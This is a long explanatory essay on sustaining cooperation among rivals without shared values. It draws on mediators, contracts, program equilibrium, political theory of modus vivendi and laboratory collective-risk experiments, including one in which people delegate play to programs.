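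A mediator can also fail when it aims to benefit the whole group. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator program alongside self-interested learning programs. When the mediator was rewarded only for raising the total payoff, some of the other programs refused to use it, either because its plan didn't serve them or because they could exploit those that had delegated. Ivanov and colleagues had to add constraints that made delegating worthwhile for each program. The paper also cites a proof by Monderer and Tennenholtz that in symmetric games, where all players are in the same position, some mediator can always reach the highest total payoff with everyone willing to delegate. This guarantee does not extend to rivals with unequal stakes.

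*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more cautious design. Each player tells the mediator what it would do on its own and whether the mediator may change that. The mediator changes the actions of those who agree only if none of them ends up worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit "defect" and permit changes, and the mediator then has both cooperate, which raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2. This may suit suspicious rivals better, because neither has to offer to cooperate first.

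### Contracts that move payoffs

In a contract the players agree to pay each other depending on what they do. Suppose the two companies agree that if one defects and the other cooperates, the defector pays the cooperator 1.5. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A now does better by cooperating whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Any payment above 1 has this effect, because a company gains 1 by defecting without the contract. If both companies understand the contract, they both cooperate and neither has to pay.

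Both players have to sign the contract, and they have reason to, since each expects a payoff of 2 with it and 1 without it. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that the prisoner's dilemma remains unsolved if each player commits to payments without the other's agreement. Researchers have since worked on contracts that take effect only after all players accept them.

Unlike the other mechanisms, contracts let rivals who gain a lot from shared infrastructure pay those who gain little to help preserve it. Suppose one company can repair a shared cable but would gain nothing from the repair, while another company would gain 10. The first company could earn 1 by doing something else, so it won't repair the cable for free, however often the situation repeats. If the second company contracts to pay 5 for the repair, each ends up with 5. Similarly, players in the collective-risk game who would lose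 little in a collapse, and so would not contribute, might contribute if those who would lose a lot paid them.

This depends on enforcement. If a court makes a defector pay only with probability c, the expected payment is 1.5c. That must be above 1, so c must be above 2/3. A payment of 3 would need enforcement only a little more than a third of the time, provided the defector has the money. Two firms in one country can usually rely on a court to enforce payment, but rival states often can't. The states could each leave a deposit with a third party, but they would have to trust it much as they would a mediator.

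### Programs that read each other's code

Programs can make a kind of promise that is hard for people to make, because one program can read another's code before it acts. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers who must each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Each wants the other's space open and their own closed. Each submits a program that makes the choice, and the programs can compare their texts.

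Suppose both programmers hand in the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate, and with the payoffs above each programmer gets 2. If one programmer hands in anything else, the other's program defects, and the programmer who switched gets at most 1. So cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

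Tennenholtz also proves a counterpart of the folk theorem. Programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it to, which again includes lopsided deals.

Exact matching is brittle because one extra space makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that doesn't compare text. With a small probability it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but eventually a simulation cooperates outright, which ends the chain, and both programs cooperate. If the chance of cooperating outright is 5%, a program that always defects earns only 1.1 on average against this one.

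*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs that simulate each other can't support every outcome in Tennenholtz's result unless they share a source of random numbers.

Conditional promises can also contradict each other. If one player commits to copying the other and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of two shops that each advertise a television for 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor by 50. Agents therefore need a shared format in which every pair of promises leads to a definite result. They also need proof that the code they read is the code that will run, but rivals may not want to show each other their code.

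### What Theorem 1 of *CoopEval* guarantees

One theorem by Tewolde and colleagues covers all four mechanisms they compare. It applies to any game in which players choose once, at the same time, from a finite list of actions, and which has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers to it. In such a game, mediation and contracts can give the players the payoffs of the better outcome in equilibrium. Repetition, and reputation with higher-order information, can do the same if the probability of playing another round is high enough.

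The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, which means that each player's plan remains its best choice from every point in the game onward, even after someone deviates, so the plans contain no empty threats.

All four proofs use much the same idea. The players aim for the better outcome, and if anyone departs from the plan, they fall back on the original equilibrium. The fallback is believable because it was already an equilibrium. Under mediation and contracts, the players first propose and vote on mediators or contracts, and they also fall back if the right one doesn't win. Most of the individual arguments were known before, and for some kinds of games the older folk theorems are stronger. The new theorem puts the mechanisms on an equal footing in theory, but it doesn't show that they would work equally well in practice.

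The theorem also applies beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In the collective-risk game where the six players knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 140 units, each would have kept 16.7 for certain if all had paid 23.3. In equilibrium, each paid 19.4 and expected to keep 9.6. Suppose payments must come from a fixed list that includes both amounts. A mediator could offer to pay 23.3 on each player's behalf if all six delegate, and 19.4 on behalf of each player who delegates if anyone stays out. A player who stays out while the others delegate can then expect at most 9.6, so delegating, which leaves each player with 16.7, is better. The players could then be sure of reaching the threshold without knowing where it is.

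### Choosing an equilibrium

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but everyone defecting and rejecting every contract is still an equilibrium too. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that LLM agents may fail to recognise the good equilibrium, carry it out wrongly, or settle on another one.

Rivals may also disagree about which good equilibrium they want. Suppose A will sign the contract only if B also pays it a fee of 0.9. B should still accept, because it would end up with 1.1 instead of the 1 it gets without a contract. But B can make the same demand of A, and if both insist, they sign nothing and get 1 each. Handing the decision to representatives doesn't remove this danger. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, two countries send brilliant strategists to settle a dispute, and war remains possible because the strategists may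 not choose the same equilibrium.

A vote can help players settle on the same proposal. Tewolde and colleagues expect that players would struggle to do this without a vote when several proposals are similar, so they let players approve as many as they like and put only the winner into effect. But the rivals still have to agree on the voting rule and on who counts the votes.

### The same mathematics for harmful bargains

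The theorem compares outcomes only by what the players get. Suppose the two companies cooperate as a cartel, like the firms in Green and Porter's model, by keeping their prices high. Their joint profit rises from 2 to 4, and their customers lose 5. The calculations above do not change. The companies can sustain high prices if δ is at least 1/2, and a mediator or a contract would help them as much as it would help two companies maintaining a network.

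Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion. This is a practical problem for operators of shared systems. A public log of every user's actions makes it easier to catch a user who overloads the server, but if the users also sell to the same customers, the log helps them notice when one of them cuts prices.

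## Can cooperation last without shared values? Political theory and the problem of shifting power

The two companies that share a network can keep it running without wanting the same things, as long as each finds cooperation worthwhile. Political theorists call this a modus vivendi, a peace that each side keeps because it currently benefits, not because they share principles. They have mostly written about people who live under one government but have different religions or ideas of a good life, and they disagree about whether such a peace can last.

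### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651 after nearly a decade of civil war in England, gave the classic argument from self-interest. People may disagree about God and the king, but nearly all of them fear death and want a comfortable life, so each has reason to obey a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. The philosopher John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, points out that Hobbes assumed people were purely selfish without believing it. Hobbes thought the assumption was accurate enough for his purposes, because he saw no other common ground to argue from in a country split by sects and factions.

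Hobbes's solution needs a sovereign, which rival states don't have. Rawls also describes a looser tradition in which Montesquieu, Hume, Madison and Kant hoped that a well-designed constitution could steer competing interests towards public ends, for example by balancing one power against another. None of the four thought self-interest was the only motive that mattered.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995) that people who can't agree on basic principles can often agree on a particular result. Some people may want a law protecting an endangered species for religious reasons, and others because the species might yield a medicine. They can pass the law without settling who is right. Rival states could likewise agree to leave an undersea cable alone, one because its banks use it and the other because its armed forces do. But such an agreement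 gives little guidance in a new case. If four agents cap themselves at 25 requests for four different reasons, they have no agreed principle for deciding what to do when a fifth agent arrives.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) bring this outlook to AI in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They object to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which they find in much AI safety work. It holds that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry. They propose to drop the assumption of convergence, treat disagreement as permanent, and ask how people manage to live together anyway.

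Their answer is conventions, norms and institutions. Drivers with different destinations follow the same traffic laws, and legislators who oppose each other on nearly everything follow the same rules of debate. People may comply with a rule they dislike because they accept the procedure behind it, because the state forces them to, because they benefit from the system as a whole, or out of habit.

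The paper is an essay, and its main evidence is that many moral disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This is a fair reason to doubt the axiom, but much weaker evidence that institutions can last without common values, since societies with these disagreements may share more values than their public arguments suggest.

### Rawls's objection

Rawls also thinks that disagreement about the good life is permanent, and that only oppressive state power could end it. But he doesn't think self-interest is enough to hold a society together. He compares a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Prudent negotiators make sure that neither state can gain by breaking the treaty, once the damage to its reputation is counted. Such a treaty is much like the Nash equilibria of the previous sections. But both states remain ready to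 pursue their aims at the other's expense, and may do so if conditions change.

His example is the religious conflict of the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but toleration would end as soon as one side became dominant.

Rawls's alternative is an overlapping consensus, in which people with different beliefs support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. One person may support freedom of conscience because her religion teaches that faith must be free, and another because he has read Mill and values individuality. Rawls's test is whether people would still support the principles if their own side became strong enough to do without them. Two states that leave each other's power grids alone only because they fear retaliation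 would fail this test.

He was writing about the constitution of a democracy, where basic rights are at stake. He accepts that, within such a framework, groups can often work together simply because their interests converge. Users of a shared server may need much less from each other than citizens do.

### Replies to Rawls

In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), the British philosopher John Gray defends modus vivendi as an ideal. "We do not need common values in order to live together in peace," he writes. He argues that people need common institutions instead. Gray thinks humans can live well in many incompatible ways, so disagreement about how to live need not mean somebody has made a mistake.

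He also doubts that shared principles would settle much. The opposing communities in Northern Ireland might appeal to the same principles of justice and still reach opposite conclusions about who had wronged whom. This seems to be his best point against Rawls, because a consensus on principles could leave the dispute unresolved.

Alessandro Ferrara, in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, replies that Gray misreads Rawls. On Ferrara's reading, an overlapping consensus is an ideal to work towards, or a standard for judging actual societies, so the fact that most existing arrangements fall short of it would not count against it. Gray says more about why the sides needn't agree than about what would restrain a side that had become strong enough to win.

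Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, takes up that problem and assumes that citizens are purely self-interested. She thinks the treaty is a bad comparison because a state's power grows outside the treaty, whereas a governing party gets its power from the constitution and can lose it at the next election. The parties know this when they accept the constitution, and each accepts it because it expects to do better over the long run, even if it sometimes loses. A government that tried to cancel elections would need many people to go along with it, so citizens can deter it if they expect one another to resist. Each citizen has a selfish reason to defend an opponent's rights, since they may need the same help later.

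Basu's argument shows that cooperation based on self-interest can survive a change of government, but part of it is true by definition, because a democracy whose winners had reason to cheat would not count as self-enforcing. The argument also applies mainly to power that the rules assign, such as that held by the chair of a committee that sets network standards. Rawls's worry still applies to a firm that grows from a tenth of the network's traffic to most of it, because the rules did not assign that power.

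Still, a modus vivendi can survive a change in circumstances. Suppose the two companies have a continuation probability of 0.9. A company that cheats then loses 9 on average in later rounds, so its payoff from cheating could rise from 3 to 11 before cheating became worthwhile. Negotiators can try to build in a margin like this so that the agreement can survive fairly large shifts.

Rawls thinks that a modus vivendi can grow into something more durable. People first accept toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless war. Over generations they see what it achieves and come to trust others who visibly do their part. Most people's wider beliefs are also loose enough to adjust, and he suggests that it is hard to keep believing that people are damned after long cooperating with them on fair terms. This process relies on human psychology. The managers of two firms may come to trust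 each other this way, but there is no reason to expect two programs to do so unless somebody designed or trained them to.

### How much the sides must still agree on

Neither Gray nor Leibo and colleagues think people can live together with nothing in common. Gray believes in universal goods and evils, and calls some regimes thoroughly illegitimate. Leibo and colleagues concede that peaceful disagreement often depends on widely held procedural norms and shared condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They regard these norms as human inventions that people have good practical reasons to defend.

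The agents sharing the server would have to agree on what counts as a request, how to measure the load, and who decides whether an agent has broken the cap. Rawls says an agreement on principles is worthless without an agreement on how to assess the evidence. Basu's argument relies on a similar agreement, since citizens can't resist a violation together unless they recognise it as one.

This agreement doesn't have to be moral. Two drivers can both keep to the right without sharing anything except a wish not to crash. It is harder to explain why a powerful agent would obey a ruling against it. The arrangement is still a modus vivendi if the agent obeys because defiance would leave it worse off. But if it obeys because it thinks the procedure was valid, one of the motives Leibo and colleagues list, it shares a value with its opponents and is some way towards Rawls's consensus. The two camps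 may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

Leibo and colleagues also don't assume that rivals will come to agree on factual questions, which makes their task harder. They argue that standards of evidence vary between cultures, as other norms do. If so, rivals can't assume they will agree on whether somebody cut a cable deliberately. A count of requests should be easier to agree on than a motive, which gives designers of shared computer systems an advantage over peace negotiators.

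### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

So far each company has cared only about its own payoff. In "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states also worry about how much their partners gain, because a partner may later become an enemy. A state may therefore reject a deal that benefits it if the other side would benefit more. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains.

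To see its effect, let each company subtract w times its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual cooperation is now worth 2 − 2w a round and mutual defection 1 − w. Cheating a cooperative rival is still worth 3, because the rival gets nothing. If any defection leads to permanent mutual defection, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

(2 − 2w)/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ(1 − w)/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (1 + 2w)/(2 + w).

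| Weight on the rival's payoff (w) | Minimum continuation probability | Average length of such a relationship, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1 | Out of reach | – |

At w = 1 the two companies are in pure conflict, and the threat of mutual defection no longer deters anyone.

Concern for relative gains also rules out many unequal deals, such as the one that gave company A an average of 4/3 a round and company B 7/3. At w = 0.5, A values this deal at about 0.17 a round and mutual defection at 0.5, so it prefers mutual defection. A would accept the deal only if w were at most 0.25. Side payments can solve this. If B pays A half a unit each round, both average 11/6, and A has reason to cooperate again.

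Contracts and mediators sustain cooperation better than repetition does when companies care about relative gains. Under the earlier contract, a company that cheats a cooperative rival pays it 1.5. At w = 0.5, cheating is then worth 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, while cooperating is worth 1. The contract works for any w below 1, even if the companies meet only once, and so does a mediator that cooperates only when both companies delegate to it. At w = 1, neither company has a reason to sign the contract or delegate to the mediator.

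Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter much less once there are more than two states. Suppose each pair of n companies shares a separate cable, and each company subtracts w times the average payoff of its n − 1 rivals from its own payoff. Each rival's payoff then has a weight of only w/(n − 1). Even at w = 1, the minimum continuation probability needed for cooperation falls from 1 with two companies to 0.8 with three and 0.67 with five. Two companies that refuse to cooperate with each other also fall behind all the others.

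This reasoning applies more easily to separate deals between pairs than to a system that everyone shares. In the four-agent example, a healthy server helps all the rivals equally, so an agent that subtracts the full average payoff of the other three from its own has no reason to protect it. At half that weight, the continuation probability needed for restraint is about 0.51, compared with 0.23 for agents that ignore relative gains. Adding more users wouldn't change the result at full weight. Having some rivals on a different server would help, because an agent that wrecked its own server would fall behind them.

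Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, argued that relative gains matter because of what a state can do with them. If a state would lose little by fighting, it can use its advantage to attack its partner, and cooperation becomes difficult. If fighting would do enough harm to the states involved, they can cooperate even when they care only about their own absolute gains. Grieco, Snidal and Powell continued the debate in the *American Political Science Review* in 1993, and Grieco still regarded relative gains as a serious obstacle. In Powell's view, w depends on circumstances, and institutions can lower it by making it harder for a state to use its gains against its partner. Two firms whose customers can switch freely have more reason to fear each other's gains than two firms that serve separate regions.

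### Agents that could manage without the system

Agents also differ in how badly they need the shared system. An agent's outside option is what it still has if the system fails or it leaves the arrangement. Suppose that a player in the collective-risk game would still have b units after a collapse, perhaps because it has a backup network. Paying x is then worthwhile if

40 − x ≥ (1 − p) × 40 + pb,

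so the most it will pay is p(40 − b). At p = 0.9 and b = 20, this is 18 units, half of the 36 that a player without a backup would pay and slightly less than its equal share of 20.

If only one player has such a backup, the others can cover the difference by paying 20.4 each. If all six have one, they will pay at most 108 in total, and the group misses the target. This is sensible given their payoffs, because each would keep 20 units for certain by paying its share but expects 22 by paying nothing and taking the risk. The people who suffer may be outside the game, such as small customers who depend on the network and have no backup.

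Outside options also weaken repeated cooperation. If either company can leave the shared network after a breakdown and earn 1.5 a round elsewhere, rather than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, the minimum continuation probability needed to sustain cooperation rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If a company could earn 2 elsewhere, it would lose nothing by cheating and leaving.

Backups make a collapse less harmful, but they also give each user less reason to prevent one. A group could pay users who have backups to contribute, and it could also require a deposit that members forfeit if they leave after breaking the rules. Banning backups would strengthen cooperation too, but it would leave weaker users at the mercy of whoever controls the system, and rivals are unlikely to accept it.

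### A rival that is growing stronger

Rawls's main worry was that power shifts. James Fearon made a related argument about states in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). War is destructive, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may still fight is a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep the settlement once it has the power to demand more.

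Suppose the companies' network will earn 10 units a year for five years. At the start of any year, either company can try to seize it. An attempt costs each company 2 units, and the winner keeps all the remaining earnings. Company A has an even chance of winning this year. From next year, company B will be much larger, and A's chance will fall to 10%.

If A attacks now, each side expects 0.5 × 50 − 2 = 23 units, whereas an equal split without a fight would give each 25. But next year, with 40 units left, A could expect only 0.1 × 40 − 2 = 2 from fighting, so B would not need to leave it more than that. Even if B let A keep all of this year's 10 units, A would end up with only 12. A therefore attacks now, although both would be better off if B could keep a promise to share equally.

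Neither company has misjudged the other or acted out of spite. The result is somewhat worse than Rawls's example suggests, because he expected toleration to end when one side became dominant, but here the declining side breaks the peace first, while it still has a chance.

Institutions can ease this problem by making the promise believable. Next year B could gain 18 by cutting A's remaining share from 20 to 2, so B would lose the temptation if it had to forfeit a deposit of more than 18, held by a reliable third party, for doing so. B must have the money now and must not grow strong enough to take the deposit back. Slowing the shift in power can also work. If A's chance of winning fell only to 40% and then stayed there, A could secure 14 in the later years. Adding all of this year's 10 would give it 24, more than it expects from attacking. In this example, A would do better by attacking only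 if its chance were going to fall below 37.5%. Agreements that cap a rival's growth, such as some arms control treaties, can help for this reason.

Leibo and colleagues also want to limit shifts of power. They favour what Ostrom called polycentric governance, with many overlapping centres of authority, and think the main danger is that one entity or close coalition will gain overwhelming power. This is sensible, but it brings them close to Rawls's premise. If the institutions work only while power is spread out, something must keep it spread out, and an agent that is gaining power will have less and less reason to help. Basu's solution works best when the rules are set early enough that an agent can grow only within them, for example when a network's operator controls how much capacity each firm may use.

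### Agents that gain from collapse

An outside option can be so good that the agent wants the system to fail. If one player in the collective-risk game owns a competing network and would have 60 units after a collapse, the formula p(40 − b) gives −18 at p = 0.9. This player will contribute nothing, and it would give up as much as 18 units to make the group miss the target.

The other five can still reach 120 without it by contributing 24 each, but they must also protect the system from sabotage. They could pay the saboteur 18 units to leave the system alone, at only 3.6 more each, but this would give others a reason to threaten sabotage too. Raising the cost of an attack above 18 units avoids this problem, provided the owners can detect attacks and identify the attacker.

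Some agents may refuse to cooperate whatever they are offered. In *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, a review of Gray's book, Roger Hausheer imagines a member of a warrior class who would rather dominate others or go down fighting than live in peace. Gray could reply that this way of life fails by the standard of universal goods, but that wouldn't give the warrior a reason to stop. The mechanisms in *CoopEval* don't help either, because they all need an outcome that every player strictly prefers to the breakdown of cooperation. The other users can only restrict such a warrior's access to the system or build it so that he can't bring it down.

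Hausheer adds that the trouble often starts with much more ordinary disagreements. One group may see interference in its affairs where another sees peaceful coexistence. For example, a network operator that inspects everyone's traffic for attacks may believe it is protecting the system, while a rival sees the inspection as spying.

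## Laboratory experiments with people

Researchers have tested much of this theory by having people, usually students, play the games for real money. The players respond to the risk of collapse roughly as the theory predicts. But they often fail to reach outcomes that would suit all of them, and they sometimes cooperate where a selfish player would not.

### How high the risk must be

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues had students play the collective-risk game with 40 euros each and a group target of 120 euros. If a group missed the target, its members faced a 90%, 50% or 10% risk of losing their savings.

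| Chance of losing everything | Groups that reached the target | Kept by paying an equal share | Expected if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | 20 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | 20 | 36 |

At 10%, a risk-neutral group does better by risking the loss, and at 50% it does equally well either way, so these failures fit the theory. The failures at 90% are harder to explain. Those five groups narrowly missed the target rather than settling on the equilibrium where nobody pays. A near miss leaves each player expecting only about 2 euros, half of what they could expect if nobody paid, because the group has already paid nearly the full amount.

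With only ten groups, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports a rerun of the 90% game in which 8 of 12 groups succeeded, bringing the total to 13 of 22. The original players may also have had a motive that the theory leaves out. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* explains that if a group reached the target, its contributions paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

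### An uncertain loss and an uncertain threshold

According to the theory, users can cooperate to prevent a collapse when they don't know how bad it would be, but not when they are unsure where the threshold lies. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten.

Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at 1 euro each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost 15 euros. In some groups the loss was instead equally likely to be anything from 10 to 20 euros, in some the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and in some both were uncertain. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips.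 Neither was binding. The averages per group were:

| What was uncertain | Chips proposed | Chips pledged | Chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the loss did no harm. But when the threshold was uncertain, 16 of the 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other four still faced at least an 80% chance of it. If all ten members of a group had each bought 20 chips, they would have avoided the loss and each gone home with 30 euros, including a 20-euro reserve they could not spend. Instead, members averaged about 19 euros at most.

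The theory predicted that players facing an uncertain threshold would buy no chips, so in one respect they did better than expected. But more than a third of them bought exactly ten, the number available at the low price. Buying a cheap chip took only a little goodwill, because it cost the buyer 10 cents and brought the group 50, but the group also needed players to buy the expensive chips, which took much more.

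When the threshold was known, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged, and players said that they had chosen their proposals to get others to contribute. Players thus used the same opportunity to communicate for honest planning when the threshold was known and for bargaining when it was uncertain, as one would expect if a known threshold makes the problem one of coordination. Success was fragile even when nothing was uncertain. In each of the two groups that failed under that condition, a single member had bought far fewer chips than promised.

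In their 2014 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg looked for the point where cooperation breaks down. The theory predicted that this would happen at a range 15.8 chips wide.

| Threshold, in chips | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
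| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145-to-155 game still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. None of the groups in the 140-to-160 game avoided it. Cooperation therefore broke down at a range width somewhere between 10 and 20, as predicted. The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and aren't a replication.

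Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty, but the groups still failed. This suggests that gradual improvements in measurement may not solve the problem, which strengthens the case for an operator to set an exact limit of its own.

Other experimenters have found much the same. In a related game, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, report that every group that knew the threshold succeeded and that uncertainty about it was generally harmful. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) reviews experiments in which people take from a common pool that collapses if they take too much, and reports that they overuse the pool when they don't know its limit. Some experimenters find that groups do better when they know how likely each possible threshold is, but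 others find no significant difference.

### Unequal wealth and non-binding pledges

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues had 240 Magdeburg students play the collective-risk game at a 50% risk. A computer set everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In half of the 40 groups, each player paid 2 euros a round. In the others, three players paid 4 euros a round and three paid nothing, which left the "poor" with 28 euros and the "rich" with 40 at the start of the fourth round. Every group's pool held 36 euros at that point.

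Half of the groups of each type could also announce, before the fourth and the eighth rounds, how much they meant to pay. These are the numbers that reached the target:

| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The groups with an equal start and no pledges did much better than Milinski's at the same risk, possibly because of the payments they had already made. With 34 euros left, a player who keeps paying 2 a round ends with 20 if the group succeeds, whereas each player can expect only 17 if everyone stops. In Milinski's game, both figures were 20.

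Pledges seem to help, but the evidence is weak. Overall, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. If pledges had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 6% of the time. The same calculation for equal starts, which had 12 successes against 8 for unequal starts, gives about 17%.

How much rich and poor players contributed within each group is better evidence that inequality matters. If everyone pays 2 euros a round from the fourth round on, a rich player ends with 26 euros and a poor one with 14. Poor players could expect 14 anyway if everyone stopped paying, so they gain nothing from this arrangement. The rich have to pay more to give the poor a reason to contribute, and in successful groups they did. Rich and poor players in those groups each paid about 20 euros over the whole game. In failing groups the rich paid 12.83 euros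 and the poor 18.17, although 12 euros of the poor players' payments were set by the computer.

Rich players also paid more early on in groups that later succeeded. In the fourth round, the first in which players could choose how much to pay, rich players paid an average of 3.17 euros in those groups and 2.06 in groups that failed. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by the rich is decisive. They may be right, but a group that happens to contain generous people will probably pay more at the start and also succeed, so the comparison doesn't prove that early generosity causes success.

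The players also disagreed, predictably, about fairness. 90% of the poor players said the rich should pay more, compared with 62% of the rich players. Large and small users of a shared network could easily disagree in the same way about who should pay for repairs.

In another experiment on collective risk, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), players who could share their mood and expectations did better, but committed free-riders didn't change their behavior. The improvement came from cooperative players, who kept contributing even when the group had fallen behind.

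### Talk and fines in a common pool

Many shared resources have no threshold to focus people's attention. Suppose eight players divide their tokens between a private investment that pays 5 cents a token and a common pool. If they put a total of X tokens into the pool, it pays 23X − X²/4 cents, split in proportion to each player's contribution. The group earns 18X − X²/4 cents more than it would by investing those tokens privately, and this gain peaks at 324 cents when X is 36.

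A player who puts x tokens into the pool gains x(18 − X/4) cents, where X is the total put in by all eight players. This gain is highest when 18 − X/4 − x/4 = 0. Because the players are alike, X = 8x, which gives x = 8. Together they put in 64 tokens and gain 128 cents, about 40% of the most they could have gained.

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) used games of this kind to compare groups that could talk, once or repeatedly, groups that could fine one another, and groups that could talk once and then fine. Selfish players should ignore talk, as on the four-agent server, and leave the cost of fining to others.

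Groups that could talk came much closer to the best yield, especially when they could talk repeatedly. Players who could not talk paid to fine those who took too much, but the fines and the cost of imposing them used up much of what the group gained from restraint. Fines worked far better in groups that had talked first, and best in those that had agreed on their own system of fines.

A later experiment, reported in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that letting people punish one another raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not they could also talk. Talking was significantly more effective, and it worked without punishment. Both studies found that talking helps, but their results differ on what fines add. Fines carry a further risk among rivals, because a user who can fine a competitor may do so for reasons unrelated to the resource.

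### Students, small stakes and simulated losses

Players in these games could lose a few tens of euros, which the experimenters had just given them. Barrett and Dannenberg added the 20-euro reserve so that nobody would lose their own money. It isn't clear which way this biases the results, because low stakes make it easier to be generous but also easier to be careless.

Most of the players were students, including several hundred at one German university. They were anonymous to each other and had no history of conflict. No player had a reason to want another to end up poorer, so the results provide little evidence about the relative gains that worry rival states. Players also could not attack the pool or leave for another one.

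The games were also short. Players in the collective-risk game made ten payments and knew which was the last, whereas users of a real network usually expect to go on sharing it. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that came a little closer to those conditions by leaving players unsure how many rounds they had. Players became more polarised, and successful groups paid earlier.

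Finally, the experiments simulated the collapse with a lottery or a spinning wheel. Players usually knew the odds, and everyone in a group suffered at once. In a real system, users may argue about the odds for years, see a few partial failures first, and suffer very unequally when the collapse comes.

### Sending a program to play

The students also made every decision themselves, while firms and states act through staff and, increasingly, through software. Fernández Domingos and colleagues asked what happens when people choose a program to play the collective-risk game for them and can't change it once the game starts.

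In one version, 90 people each picked one of five simple programs, which were labelled only with letters. Three of the programs paid 0, 2 or 4 units in every round whatever the others did. A "compensator" paid only if the other five players had together paid 10 or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" program paid only if they had together paid 10 or more. In another version, 48 people built their own program by setting its first payment, a trigger level, and what to pay when the others' total was above, at or below that level. The risk was 90% throughout.

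| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 |
| Programs chosen from the menu | 13 of 15 |
| Programs that participants had customised | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three programs | 11 of 16 |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the programs worked as commitment devices. People chose them with the group's target in mind, before anyone had disappointed them, and could not later give in to temptation or retaliate. The choices fit this explanation. About 41% of the people who built a program made one that paid more when others paid less, and only 8% made one that never paid.

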